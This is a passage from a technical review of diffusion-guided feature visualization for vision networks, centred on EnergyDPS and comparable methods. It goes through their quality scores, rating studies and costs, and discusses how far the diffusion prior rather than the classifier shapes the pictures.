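EnergyDPS applies training-free guidance to a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without class labels, with a(x) as the objective. Zhou and colleagues prove that such a sampler would draw exactly from the tilted distribution if it used the right correction at every noise level. A separate network could learn that correction, but it would have to be retrained for every feature and guidance strength, and a dictionary has thousands of features. EnergyDPS therefore uses the one-step approximation.

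The implementation also departs from the theory by switching the guidance off when a(x) passes a preset cap and back on when a(x) falls below it. This prevents occasional extreme activations, but the samples no longer correspond to a single β.

To make the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues tuned every method to reach about the same activation as the four ImageNet photographs that activate each feature most. The generated images therefore show each feature only near its strongest activation and leave out much of what a distribution of images could reveal. For one feature, weakly activating samples showed green courts and line markings, while strongly activating ones showed a tennis ball. A viewer who saw only the strongly activating samples would probably call it a ball feature and miss the court.

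### Image quality

The baselines were the four top-activating photographs, MACO, and DiffExplainer with five free prompt vectors. On 100 randomly chosen features with high activations, the mean activation was 16.5 for MACO, 16.2 for EnergyDPS and 15.3 for DiffExplainer.

Zhou and colleagues scored the generated pictures with two automatic measures of image quality, neither of which needs a reference image. QualiCLIP uses CLIP to judge quality, and NRQM comes from research on enlarging low-resolution images. Higher scores are better on both. The layer-20 row below covers the 100 features, and the other rows come from transcoders trained on a shallower and a deeper layer.

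| Layer | QualiCLIP, MACO | QualiCLIP, DiffExplainer | QualiCLIP, EnergyDPS | NRQM, MACO | NRQM, DiffExplainer | NRQM, EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 5.43 | 6.83 | 8.05 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| 25 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 4.46 | 5.86 | 7.87 |

On layer 20, EnergyDPS scores far above MACO on NRQM and almost the same as DiffExplainer. The paper's text mistakenly reverses these comparisons. EnergyDPS's lead over MACO on QualiCLIP shrinks with depth and is gone by layer 25. This is a weakness, because deeper layers usually hold the more abstract features that people most want explained.

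Neither measure takes the feature into account. An unguided sample from the ImageNet diffusion model might well get a good score while showing nothing relevant to the feature, so these figures are evidence that the images are realistic but little evidence that they are faithful to the feature.

### The blinded ratings

The ratings address the question more directly. For each of the 100 features and each method, a rater saw a grid of four generated pictures without the method's name. The rater described what the pictures had in common and scored how clearly it was visible. A score of 1 meant no shared concept was visible, 2 a vague hint, 3 a reasonably visible concept and 4 a very clear one. Two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, did the same task.

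| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

Zhou and colleagues report human averages of 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, but these match the averages for only the first three of the four people. Averaging all four gives 2.88, 2.02 and 1.79, which keeps EnergyDPS first but puts MACO ahead of DiffExplainer.

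Every rater put EnergyDPS first, which is the best evidence in its favour. The size of its lead is much less certain, because the lead over MACO falls from 0.86 to 0.30 without Person 3. That rater gave MACO almost the lowest possible score throughout and gave EnergyDPS a higher average than any other rater did. The raters' descriptions of EnergyDPS pictures also agreed slightly more. Their variance in CLIP's text representation was 0.251, against 0.264 for DiffExplainer and 0.292 for MACO.

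Even with the method names hidden, a MACO picture is easy to tell from one that looks like a photograph. The scoring instructions also rewarded "visually informative" images, so a rater who preferred realistic pictures would have favoured EnergyDPS.

The ratings also leave out the four real photographs, which would probably have scored well and are the explanation people would use by default. So it is unclear whether people learn more about a feature from EnergyDPS's pictures than from the feature's top photographs. In Zhou and colleagues' examples, EnergyDPS's pictures resemble the photographs, while DiffExplainer's often drift towards other content. This is some evidence that EnergyDPS's pictures are faithful, but they would tend to resemble the photographs anyway, because the photographs come from ImageNet and EnergyDPS's diffusion model was trained on it.

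### Does a clear picture lead to a correct reading?

A viewer can feel sure about a feature and still be wrong. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured viewers' confidence and accuracy on SAE features of six vision transformers. Two had learned from labelled images, and the other four were *foundation models*, large general-purpose networks that people adapt to many tasks. The features were among those that mattered most to a simple classifier built on each network. The analysis covered 377 participants.

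Participants saw a MACO picture of the feature and nine photographs that strongly excite it, with heatmaps. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. A click scored 50 on a spot with average activation and 100 on the strongest spot. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Network | Training | Median click score | Confidence |
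|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | No labels | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | No labels | 71.0 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features and worst at locating them. EnergyDPS's ratings measure how clearly a concept seems visible, so they could contain the same kind of error. The click test would be a good check.

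The study also suggests that SAE features are fairly readable without a diffusion model. It can't show how much the MACO pictures helped, because all participants saw them together with the photographs. The ViT-B trained with labels did better on both clicks and descriptions than the four foundation models of similar size. If that also holds for larger networks, DINOv3 is a harder test than a supervised classifier.

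Some researchers still judge feature pictures by eye. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualizes features inside a diffusion model, says this is because there is no accepted metric for human interpretability.

### Neurons stay hard to read

EnergyDPS can also target a single neuron. Zhou and colleagues generated four pictures for each of 100 random neurons and had GPT-5.4 rate them on the same scale. The neurons averaged 2.24, compared with 2.90 for the SAE features, and 28% of neurons scored 3 or 4, compared with 74% of features. The four pictures of a neuron often emphasized different textures or fragments of objects.

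GPT-5.4 rated neurons drawn by EnergyDPS hardly clearer than SAE features drawn by MACO, which averaged 2.09. Changing the unit seems to matter about as much as changing the method. This fits Ghiasi and colleagues' suspicion that some unreadable pictures accurately show units with no single meaning. However, the comparison depends on one AI rater, and Zhou and colleagues call it a pilot.

Part of the improvement also comes from using a sparse autoencoder to find directions that are easier to picture than individual neurons. These directions are of little help to someone who needs to understand a particular neuron.

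### Time and memory

Zhou and colleagues measured each method on one Nvidia H100 processor.

| Method | Seconds per picture | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Searching ImageNet | 4,252 | 3.9 GB |
| MACO | 48 | 7.8 GB |
| EnergyDPS | 96 | 14.6 GB |
| DiffExplainer | 217 | 26.5 GB |

At 96 seconds per picture, making one picture for each of 10,000 features would take about 11 days, and making the four-picture grids that the raters saw would take about 44 days.

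The time given for searching ImageNet is misleading, because a single pass over the dataset can record the top photographs of every feature. For 10,000 features, the search takes less than half a second per feature. Photographs are by far the fastest way to explain a whole dictionary, and EnergyDPS is more practical for a few features that need closer study.

### Reconstructing everything a layer encodes

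*Feature inversion* is a related method for studying a whole layer instead of one unit. It starts from the layer's activations for a photograph and searches for another image that produces the same activations. The layer is probably insensitive to whatever differs between the two images.

Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, trained a diffusion model to do this for three supervised ImageNet classifiers: a ResNet50, a ConvNeXt and a SwinV2 transformer. Their method works as follows:

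1. Take the classifier's last feature map before it averages over positions.
2. Enlarge the map to the resolution at which the diffusion model works, and pass it through a small convolutional network.
3. Feed the result to a trainable copy of part of the diffusion model. The copy's outputs are added to those of the original, whose weights stay fixed. This design is called ControlNet.
4. Train the copy to predict noise on ImageNet photographs, always with the same generic text prompt.

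For comparison, they also trained versions that received only the *pooled* features, meaning each channel's average over the picture. The next table shows how similar the activations of the generated image and the photograph were (1 is identical in direction), and how often the classifier gave both the same top class. The last column shows how often the classifier recognized the class when the diffusion model received only a prompt with the class name.

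| Classifier | Similarity, full map | Same class, full map | Similarity, pooled | Same class, pooled | Class name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 63% | 0.09 | 22% | 68% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 0.18 | 18% | 71% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 0.14 | 23% | 72% |

The images made from full feature maps keep the layout of the photograph, and those from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 also keep much of its colour and fine detail. The last feature maps of these modern supervised classifiers evidently hold far more than a class label. Showing the right class is weak evidence of this by itself, because images generated from the class name alone do nearly as well.

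The low scores for pooled features have a different cause. These classifiers compute class scores from the pooled features, so those features contain everything needed to reproduce the decision. Yet the diffusion model produced an image of the same class only about a fifth of the time. A detail missing from a reconstruction may therefore be one that the classifier encoded but the diffusion model failed to use.

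Neukirch and colleagues also ran the other two classifiers on each set of images. SwinV2 assigned the original top class to 80% of the images made from ConvNeXt's features, compared with 76% for ConvNeXt itself. The images seem to contain mostly content that all the networks recognize, which makes them less useful for finding one network's quirks.

The trained model can also visualize part of the feature space. The researchers reduced one component of ConvNeXt's features to a quarter of its strength and generated images with and without the change from the same starting noise. They then took the median difference over five pairs. For photographs of indigo buntings, three components corresponded to the sky, the bird's head and breast, and the branches. Strengthening a component worked less well, perhaps because this produced larger activations than any in training. Each classifier and layer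 needs its own trained model, and training one took 45 to 60 hours on two processors.

### Guiding Stable Diffusion towards a feature vector

A trained decoder generates an image without any check that it has the requested features. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues, 2025) instead guides Stable Diffusion, without additional training, to minimize the squared distance between the features of the denoised estimate and the target vector. The paper tests this on CLIP's image encoder and on the pooled features of a supervised ResNet-50, using 200 photographs for each.

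The guidance is very strong. They rescale its gradient to the length of the diffusion model's noise prediction, limit extreme values and multiply the result by four. They also add noise back and repeat each denoising step, 1,000 times for each of the first five steps and eight times for each later one. The output is the image that came closest to the target at any point in the run.

For the ResNet-50, the average squared distance to the target was 8.6. The nearest other photograph in the source dataset was 70.7 away on average, and images from an existing trained decoder were 277.2 away. The trained decoder's pictures looked plausible but, by this measure, represented the target features poorly.

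A close match did not guarantee a readable picture. Three graduate students scored the generated images from 1 (no main object recognizable) to 4 (acceptably similar to the original). For CLIP, the average score was about 2.5, and about 90% of the scores indicated a recognizable main object. For the ResNet-50, 17.1% of the scores were "unrecognizable". One generated image had almost exactly the CLIP features of a grey fox, but people couldn't recognize a fox in it.

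Shirahama and colleagues suggest that such images reveal flaws in CLIP's features. Strong guidance is another possible cause, since it can push samples away from realistic images with any network. Comparing images of the same target at several guidance strengths would help separate the two causes. Each image took about two and a half hours on a consumer graphics card, which is far too long for routinely inspecting many photographs.

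### Supervised networks and a partly negative result

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) tested neurons in supervised networks and in DINOv3, using a method that needs no gradients. A language model proposes a concept, and Stable Diffusion XL generates five pictures of it. The concept's score is the neuron's average activation on those pictures. The language model receives the scores and proposes another concept, for ten rounds. For one neuron, the search moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting", which activated it more strongly.

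The evaluation used the AUC, which is the probability that a generated picture of the chosen concept excites the neuron more than a control image does. On 100 neurons per network, LINE scored 0.94 for both a supervised ViT-B and DINOv3, while the best earlier methods scored 0.79 and 0.76 respectively. Short prompts can therefore excite neurons in the last layers of both kinds of network, so DEXTER's failure on a DINOv3 feature may have been partly due to its search.

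The labels describe something that activates each neuron strongly, but they explain almost none of the variation in its activity across images. The correlation between a neuron's activation on an image and how well its label fits that image was only about 0.03 for both transformers and 0.08 for a ResNet50.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested whether generated pictures help to predict how SAE features of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 behave on new photographs. To raise or lower a feature, they moved the activations along its direction, as DiDAE does, but only at the positions where the feature was most active. A separate trained decoder then turned the changed activations into an image. They avoided a diffusion model for this step because they worried that repeated denoising would make the picture less faithful to the edit.

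GPT-5.6-Terra then received different kinds of evidence about a feature and predicted which of two new photographs would activate the feature more. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent. NABirds is a dataset of bird species.

| Evidence | NABirds, DINOv3 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8 | 74.1 | 71.1 |
| Top photographs | 66.3 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
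| Top photographs and edited images | 68.2 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
| Top and low-activation photographs | 73.0 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

The edited images helped on birds, where features differ in subtle ways such as the colour of a tail. On ImageNet with DINOv3, adding the edited images to the top photographs lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Photographs that barely activate the feature helped more than the edited images in all three columns, and they don't need a generator.

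The evaluator was an AI model, and tests that offer a choice between two photographs can make an explanation look better than it is. When Colin and colleagues replaced the informative examples in such a test with nearly uninformative ones, people still chose correctly 60% of the time for a ResNet-50. This weakness affects all the rows, so it doesn't explain why accuracy fell on ImageNet. Unreliable edits are a more likely reason. When Gu and colleagues passed the edited images back through the encoder, the activations of individual patch features changed in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

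## When does the picture show the diffusion model and not the classifier?

A guided picture can fail in two opposite ways. In *prior dominance*, nearly everything a viewer sees comes from the diffusion prior, and a different unit would have given much the same picture. At the other extreme, the classifier's gradient overrides the prior, and adversarial patterns return. Prior dominance is harder to notice because its pictures look like good results, while adversarial patterns leave a picture visibly grainy or distorted.

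### A unit that prefers something rare

Imagine a prior with only two kinds of picture. 99% of its samples show a common motif, to which the unit responds with an activation of 1. The other 1% show a rare motif, to which it responds with 2. The tilted distribution multiplies the probability of each picture by exp(β × activation), so the share of the rare motif becomes

```
share = 0.01 · e^(2β) / (0.99 · e^β + 0.01 · e^(2β)) = e^β / (99 + e^β)
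```

| β | Share of pictures with the rare motif | Chance of seeing it in a set of four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 10% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 25% |
| 4.6 | 50% | 94% |
| 7 | 92% | over 99.9% |

At β = 2, three out of four viewers who look at a set of four pictures see only the common motif, and they would name the unit after it. The name wouldn't be entirely wrong, since the unit does respond to that motif, but it misses what the unit prefers. The two motifs are level at β = ln 99, or about 4.6. In general, a rare motif draws level with a common one at

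```
β = ln( common share / rare share ) / ( rare motif's activation − common motif's activation )
```

If the rare motif had an activation of 11 instead of 2, a β of about 0.46 would be enough. This form of prior dominance therefore mainly affects units that respond only slightly more strongly to something unusual than to something common.

A motif that the prior lacks never appears, because its probability is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any factor. Zhou and colleagues make this part of their definition by allowing only distributions that give no weight to images outside the prior. A trained diffusion model probably gives hardly any image a probability of exactly zero, but this makes little practical difference. If one in a trillion of the prior's images contained the motif, and the motif raised the activation by 1, β would have to reach about 28 before images with the motif were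 as common as images without it. The sampler would probably stop producing realistic images long before that.

The average activation in the example is only 1.07 at β = 2, so someone who knows the unit can reach 2 would notice the problem. Zhou and colleagues use a similar check in EnergyDPS, raising the guidance until the pictures activate the feature about as strongly as its top four photographs do. In the example, those four photographs would all show the rare motif, and matching their activation would make the common motif almost disappear.

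The tennis feature shows the same trade-off on a real network. Its weakly activating pictures often show a court without a ball. The diffusion model can't have added those courts just as scenery around a ball, so the feature probably responds to courts too.

### When the gradient overrides the prior

The opposite failure can arise from a third kind of picture, adversarial images. Suppose these have a probability of only 10⁻²⁰ under the prior but raise the unit's activation to 30. They make up about 0.4% of the samples at β = 1.4 and practically all of them at β = 2. The rare motif never exceeds about 4% of the samples, because the adversarial images take over before it can become common. For such a unit, no setting of β would give a useful set of pictures.

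The calculation assumes a perfect sampler, so better sampling can't solve this problem. The prior would have to make adversarial images improbable enough to outweigh their higher activation, and nobody knows these probabilities for a real diffusion model. Limiting the activation helps more. If every activation above 2 counted as 2, the adversarial images would lose their advantage and the original table would apply again. EnergyDPS does roughly this by switching the guidance off above a preset cap, although an adversarial pattern can still help a picture reach the cap.

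Augustin and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion kept adversarial patterns out of their search. They relate this to *adversarial purification*, in which a diffusion model denoises an image before an ordinary classifier classifies it. The combination withstands some adversarial attacks that fool the classifier alone, and robust classifiers tend to have more meaningful gradients. But if the diffusion model and the classifier together behave like a more robust classifier, the pictures partly explain that combination, and people will usually run the classifier without a diffusion model.

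### What the prior fills in

Even with an ideal β, most of what is in a guided picture comes from the prior. Let u stand for the part of an image that affects the unit, such as sand, and v for everything else. The tilted distribution then splits into two factors:

```
q_β(u, v) = [ p(u) · exp(β · a(u)) / Z(β) ] · p(v | u)
```

Only the first factor contains β, so given the sand, the rest of the picture has the same distribution as it does without guidance. If 30% of the prior's sandy pictures contain a crab, so will 30% of the guided sandy pictures, at every guidance strength. Someone who sees crabs in several pictures out of ten may conclude that the unit responds to crabs, although they come from the diffusion model.

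We can check this with the same formula. Suppose 60% of the guided sandy pictures contain a crab instead of 30%. The odds have then risen from 3:7 to 3:2, a factor of 3.5. With exact sampling, a crab therefore adds ln(3.5)/β to the unit's activation, or about 0.63 at β = 2. An approximate sampler can also distort the odds, so a small shift would be weak evidence that the unit responds to crabs.

The diffusion model's prior fills in an especially large share of the picture when a unit responds to a small feature. If the unit responds to a beak, the prior supplies the rest of the bird, the branch and the sky. The prior can also add faults, such as Stable Diffusion's malformed hands and feet, which a viewer could mistake for something the unit responds to.

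Image types missing from the diffusion model's prior are harder to notice, because the generated pictures don't show what is missing. Augustin and colleagues report that they didn't run into such a gap in their evaluations, but looking at the generated pictures can't rule one out. A better sign would be a unit that its strongest real photographs activate far more than any generated picture does. For their 16 example neurons, the generated pictures produced higher activations than the real photographs, so there is no sign of a gap there, but gaps would most likely affect units for things that are rare on the web.

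### Prompts, helper networks and added objectives

A prompt acts as a second prior because it limits the search to images that fit the words. When DiG-IN compares two classifiers, its starting prompt names the class, and it samples with a classifier-free guidance scale of 3, which gives the text several times more weight than plain conditional sampling does.

The pictures can still be informative if one looks only at the differences between two made from the same starting picture. Augustin and colleagues ran two searches from each starting picture, one to make a ViT more confident than a ConvNeXt and one to do the reverse. For "vase", the ViT's pictures were realistic and had no flower blossoms, while the ConvNeXt's were paintings with pronounced blossoms. Only the ConvNeXt recognized colourful shower curtains, and only the ViT recognized grey ones. For "tabby cat", the ViT responded to a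 close-up of a face with large green eyes and the ConvNeXt to a more distant view without eyes. Stable Diffusion supplied the vase, the curtain and the cat in each pair, but the prompt can't explain the difference between the two pictures. Some of the difference might be due to chance, since the search uses random crops and noise. Repeating each search with the same classifiers and new crops would show how much the pictures vary by chance.

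A robust helper network influences the picture too, alongside the diffusion model and the classifier. In cone projection, its gradient may supply most of the visible features, which is how even an untrained AlexNet in Väth and colleagues' tests produced some edits that other classifiers assigned to the target class.

An added objective can change the content just as much. Zhou and colleagues tested this by guiding EnergyDPS with a DINOv3 feature and a text description at the same time. The target distribution was

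```
q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp( β · a(x) + η · f(x) )
```

where f(x) is CLIP's score for how well the image matches the text, and η is its weight. The text described a great white shark photographed underwater. They compared four pictures with nearly equal activations of the feature.

| CLIP score for the shark text | Activation of the feature |
|---|---|
| 4.2 | 16.8 |
| 10.1 | 16.7 |
| 31.3 | 17.7 |
| 40.8 | 16.1 |

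The content of the pictures changed greatly as the CLIP score rose, even though the activation stayed nearly constant, so pictures with similar activations can show different things. One possible explanation is that the feature responds to something small that all four pictures contain, and the text determines the rest. The other is that the activation comes from a faint pattern that can be present whatever the picture shows, in which case none of the pictures shows what the feature responds to. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only one feature, one text and four example pictures.

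Zhou and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how far such an objective moves the pictures. Start from the distribution that the feature alone produces, and require a higher average CLIP score r while keeping the average activation the same. If the CLIP scores in that distribution are roughly normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, their bound becomes

```
extra KL divergence ≥ (r − μ)² / (2σ²)     for r above μ
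```

The bound is zero if the feature's own pictures already match the text, on average, as well as the objective requires. It is 4.5 nats for a CLIP score three standard deviations above the mean, and it grows with the square of the distance from the mean. A text objective that matches the feature is therefore harmless, but to know whether it matches, researchers must first look at pictures made without it.

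They repeated the experiment with a reference photograph in place of the text and penalized the squared pixel difference from it. As this difference shrank, the pictures copied more of the photograph, while the activation again barely changed. Counterfactual methods use a similar penalty to keep an edit close to the original photograph, so only the changes from that photograph can be evidence about the classifier.

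The experiment is also a criticism of DiffExplainer, which adds the class probability to its objective when it sorts neurons into core and spurious ones. Pennisi and colleagues add it because their method sorts neurons by how much of the picture the class object fills. A neuron near the output may contribute to several classes, so a picture made for the neuron alone may not contain that object. The added term comes from the classifier itself, not from an outside network such as CLIP. But the pictures then show what the neuron and the class jointly favour, which can differ from what the neuron alone favours. Zhou and colleagues accept such objectives for explaining how a classifier recognizes a class, and object only when people read the result as a picture of the inner unit.

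### A prior that knows only faces

Replacing the prior is the most direct way to see its influence. Zhou and colleagues replaced theirs with a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. They used it to visualize the same 100 DINOv3 features as in their main comparison and scored the pictures with the same two automatic measures of image quality.

| Method | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|
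| MACO | 0.42 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.33 | 6.75 |
| EnergyDPS, face model | 0.48 | 6.74 |
| EnergyDPS, ImageNet model | 0.58 | 6.78 |

They call the loss of quality noticeable and conclude that a narrow prior can distort the pictures. The QualiCLIP score fell by about a sixth, but the NRQM score fell by only 0.04, and the face model still beat MACO on both measures.

The small drop in scores is better evidence about the measures than about the prior. The features came from a network trained on photographs of all kinds, and two other features of the same network seem to respond to hearts and wings. A diffusion model trained only on faces should picture most of the network's features very poorly, so the scores should have dropped much further if they depended on whether a picture shows the feature. A diffusion model could probably score well by drawing clean faces for every feature, which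 would be complete prior dominance.

The experiment would have been much more informative if Zhou and colleagues had reported the activation that the face model's pictures reached and the concepts that people saw in them. For example, if the face model's pictures of the heart feature reached an activation of about 16 and people saw hearts in them, perhaps painted on a cheek, the hearts would almost certainly come from the feature. A high activation in ordinary-looking faces would point to adversarial patterns. A low activation would mean that the face model can't draw what the feature responds to. Zhou and colleagues write that people should understand the pictures relative to the chosen prior, so a caption should name the diffusion model as well as the unit.

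### Turning up the guidance

A second experiment kept the ImageNet model and varied the strength of guidance toward the feature that seems to respond to hearts. Zhou and colleagues generated 2,000 unguided pictures as a reference, another unguided set for comparison, and 2,000 guided pictures at increasing strengths. They used the kernel inception distance (KID) to measure how far each set was from the reference. Like FID, KID compares two sets of images by their features in a separate network, and lower values mean the sets are more alike.

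| Pictures | Average activation | KID from the unguided reference |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.001 | 0.32 |
| Weak guidance | 6.2 | 29.7 |
| Medium guidance | 10.3 | 49.5 |
| Strong guidance | 16.2 | 64.7 |

This rules out prior dominance for this one feature, at least in its crudest form. Even the weakly guided set was about 90 times as far from the reference as another unguided set was. The activations also show that the diffusion model alone would almost never have produced the guided pictures. Because the score can hardly be negative, an average of 0.00123 means that at most one unguided picture in about 5,000 reached 6.2, and at most one in 13,000 reached 16.2.

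These figures also give a lower bound on how much information the classifier supplies. Picking out something that happens once in 13,000 draws takes at least ln 13,000, or about 9.5 nats, which is less than two bytes. A 256 by 256 pixel photograph takes up roughly ten thousand bytes as a JPEG. The guidance may contribute many times more than this minimum, but that would still be a small part of the picture. Since the classifier almost never determines most of the picture, the useful question is whether it determines the part that a viewer notices and names.

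We can't answer that question with KID, because it measures how far the pictures moved and not in which direction. It would rise if the pictures moved towards hearts, but also if they gained more and more artefacts. The steady increase agrees with Zhou and colleagues' theory, as they say, but stronger guidance with almost any objective would probably have the same effect. They also generated pictures of the feature at increasing strengths and used LPIPS to measure how far each was from a fixed reference image. This distance also rose with the activation, but it has the same limitation.

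Comparing the guided pictures of two unrelated features would be more informative. If the two sets were about as far from each other as each was from the unguided pictures, guidance would have moved them in different directions. If they were close together, most of the movement would be a side effect of guidance. Pixel optimization seems to have this problem, since the Fourier pictures of five dog breeds fell in the same place on Görgün and colleagues' map of ResNet50's activations.

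### Can anyone separate the two contributions?

Fel and colleagues reject any learned prior when the aim is a faithful picture. They describe three ways of using one: searching the inputs of a trained generator, following the gradient of an image's probability under a learned model, and pulling patches of the picture towards patches from the training data. The second covers guided diffusion, though they don't name it, because a diffusion model's score is such a gradient. They say in one place that separating the network's contribution from the prior's is "impossible", and in another that it is difficult.

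For a large set of pictures, "impossible" is too strong. Dividing the tilted distribution by the prior gives

```
log( q_β(x) / p(x) ) = β · a(x) − log Z(β)
```

How much more often an image appears with guidance than without it therefore depends only on the unit. In the two-motif example at β = 2, the rare motif's share rises from 1% to 6.9%, and the common motif's share falls from 99% to 93.1%. The ratio of these relative changes is 7.39, or e². Dividing its logarithm by β gives 1, the difference between the unit's responses to the two motifs. Someone who saw only the guided pictures would think the unit prefers the common motif. Comparing them with the unguided ones shows that it prefers the rare one, despite the lopsided prior.

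The objection holds for a single picture, because there is nothing to compare it with. It also holds for anything missing from the prior, because both shares are then zero. The formula describes an exact sampler, while EnergyDPS uses a one-step approximation whose errors nobody has measured on real images.

Zhou and colleagues reply that explaining a unit means describing how it reshapes the distribution of natural images, which makes the prior part of the definition. They consider this distribution a suitable reference because people can read natural images directly and the network learned from them. On this view, the prior's contribution doesn't need to be removed, as long as everyone knows which prior was used. They concede that a natural-image prior may favour plausible pictures and miss evidence that matters to the network but doesn't look natural.

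This reply works for a network that people will use on ordinary photographs. It is weaker if the network will see other images, such as medical scans, because the reference distribution is then wrong. Zhou and colleagues say that the reference should suit the domain. However, a suitable diffusion model may not exist, and the face experiment suggests that a poor choice would barely change the usual quality scores.

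Pennisi and colleagues instead defend DiffExplainer on the grounds that text embeddings allow a wider search than an image generator. A wider prior does reduce the number of missing motifs, but it doesn't help separate the diffusion model's contribution from the classifier's. DiffExplainer makes that separation harder in one respect, because its objective has no β to vary or set to zero. The natural baseline is therefore a set of pictures generated from the starting prompt. When Zhou and colleagues ran the method, they also put "photo of" before the free vectors, which by itself favours photographic pictures.

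MACO also uses a prior, and Fel and colleagues claim only that their priors are minimal. But the difference in degree matters, because an average spectrum can make a picture smoother or rougher but can't add an object, such as a crab on the sand.

### Four tests

Four comparisons can show where a feature in a picture comes from. The table gives the outcome that would support each reading.

| Test | The feature comes from the unit if | It comes from elsewhere if |
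|---|---|---|
| Unguided pictures from the same prompt and starting noise | it is rare in them and common in the guided ones | it is about as common in both |
| A second diffusion model | pictures from both models contain it at a similar activation | it appears with only one model |
| A classifier with random weights, or a random target in the same network | it disappears | it remains |
| Real photographs | those that contain it excite the unit more than similar ones that don't | both kinds excite the unit equally |

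**Unguided pictures.** Several studies have run part of this test, including DiG-IN (starting images), DiME (unguided edits of faces) and DEXTER (prompts containing only the class name). For inner units, the sweep by Zhou and colleagues comes closest, but it measured only how different the two sets of pictures were. None of these studies counted how often the feature a viewer named appears with and without guidance.

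Such a count needs many more than four pictures. In the two-motif example at β = 2, the rare motif would appear in about one of 100 unguided pictures and about seven of 100 guided ones. EnergyDPS takes 96 seconds per picture, so 100 guided pictures would take about 2.7 hours per unit. Mixing grids of four unguided pictures into a rating study would be a quicker control. Zhou and colleagues showed their raters only grids from MACO, DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS, so it is unclear how often people see a shared concept in four random ImageNet-like pictures.

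**A second diffusion model.** Among the studies of inner units, only the face experiment directly swaps the diffusion model, and it reports only image quality. UVCEs and DVCEs use different diffusion models, but they also differ in nearly everything else. Agreement between two diffusion models is stronger evidence about the classifier when their training images have little in common. Two text-to-image models trained on overlapping web collections could both add a beach to a picture of a crab because of that shared data. Disagreement is harder to interpret, since one of the models may be unable to draw the feature. If one model's pictures reach an activation of 16 and the other's stay near 2, the second model probably can't draw it.

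One check is to replace the classifier or the target with a random one. Väth and colleagues' untrained AlexNet is the clearest example, but it tested class edits with a robust helper. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Augustin and colleagues visualized a random direction or an untrained network. Both compared different units of one trained network, which is a weaker test. For instance, DiG-IN found one neuron that responds to piles of reddish sand and another that responds to larger chunks of it. It also found separate neurons for yellow leaves on the ground, withered leaves and green leaves in bushes. Such fine distinctions are unlikely to come from the prompt, although each neuron's search had its own random start, which could also make the pictures differ.

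The random target has to receive guidance of the same strength as the real one. A random network may have tiny gradients, and its pictures would then differ from the real unit's only because they were effectively unguided. Two classifiers with different adversarial directions will also produce different pictures, even if neither picture shows anything meaningful, so a difference is necessary but not sufficient to show that the pictures reflect what the classifier responds to.

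Testing on real photographs is the most convincing check, because neither the diffusion model nor the optimizer takes part in the measurement. Augustin and colleagues ran this test on CLIP's mistakes and got clear results for stone bridges but mixed ones for waffles. Bender and colleagues did something similar when they repaired classifiers and measured the gain on real images. Zhou and colleagues show the top photographs next to EnergyDPS's pictures, but they didn't check whether the concepts their raters named predict the activation on other photographs. No diffusion study of inner units appears to have made that check at scale.

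Photographs with sand also tend to contain sea and sky, but a heatmap of the unit's activation can narrow down which part of a picture activates it. Augustin and colleagues computed such heatmaps on their edited photographs for eight neurons. For the four that people had labelled spurious, 77% to 86% of the heatmap lay outside the object, compared with 31% to 50% for the four core neurons. Both groups are small, and the researchers discarded pictures in which the object had vanished or filled the frame.

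A more controlled alternative is to cut the sand out of several photographs, paste it behind unrelated objects, and compare the unit's activation with its activation for other pasted backgrounds. Pasting the other backgrounds too controls for the edges of the patch, which can also excite a unit. This method would also work for features that rarely occur together in existing images, such as the words "space bar" in front of outer space, for which the LAION search returned only a few matches.
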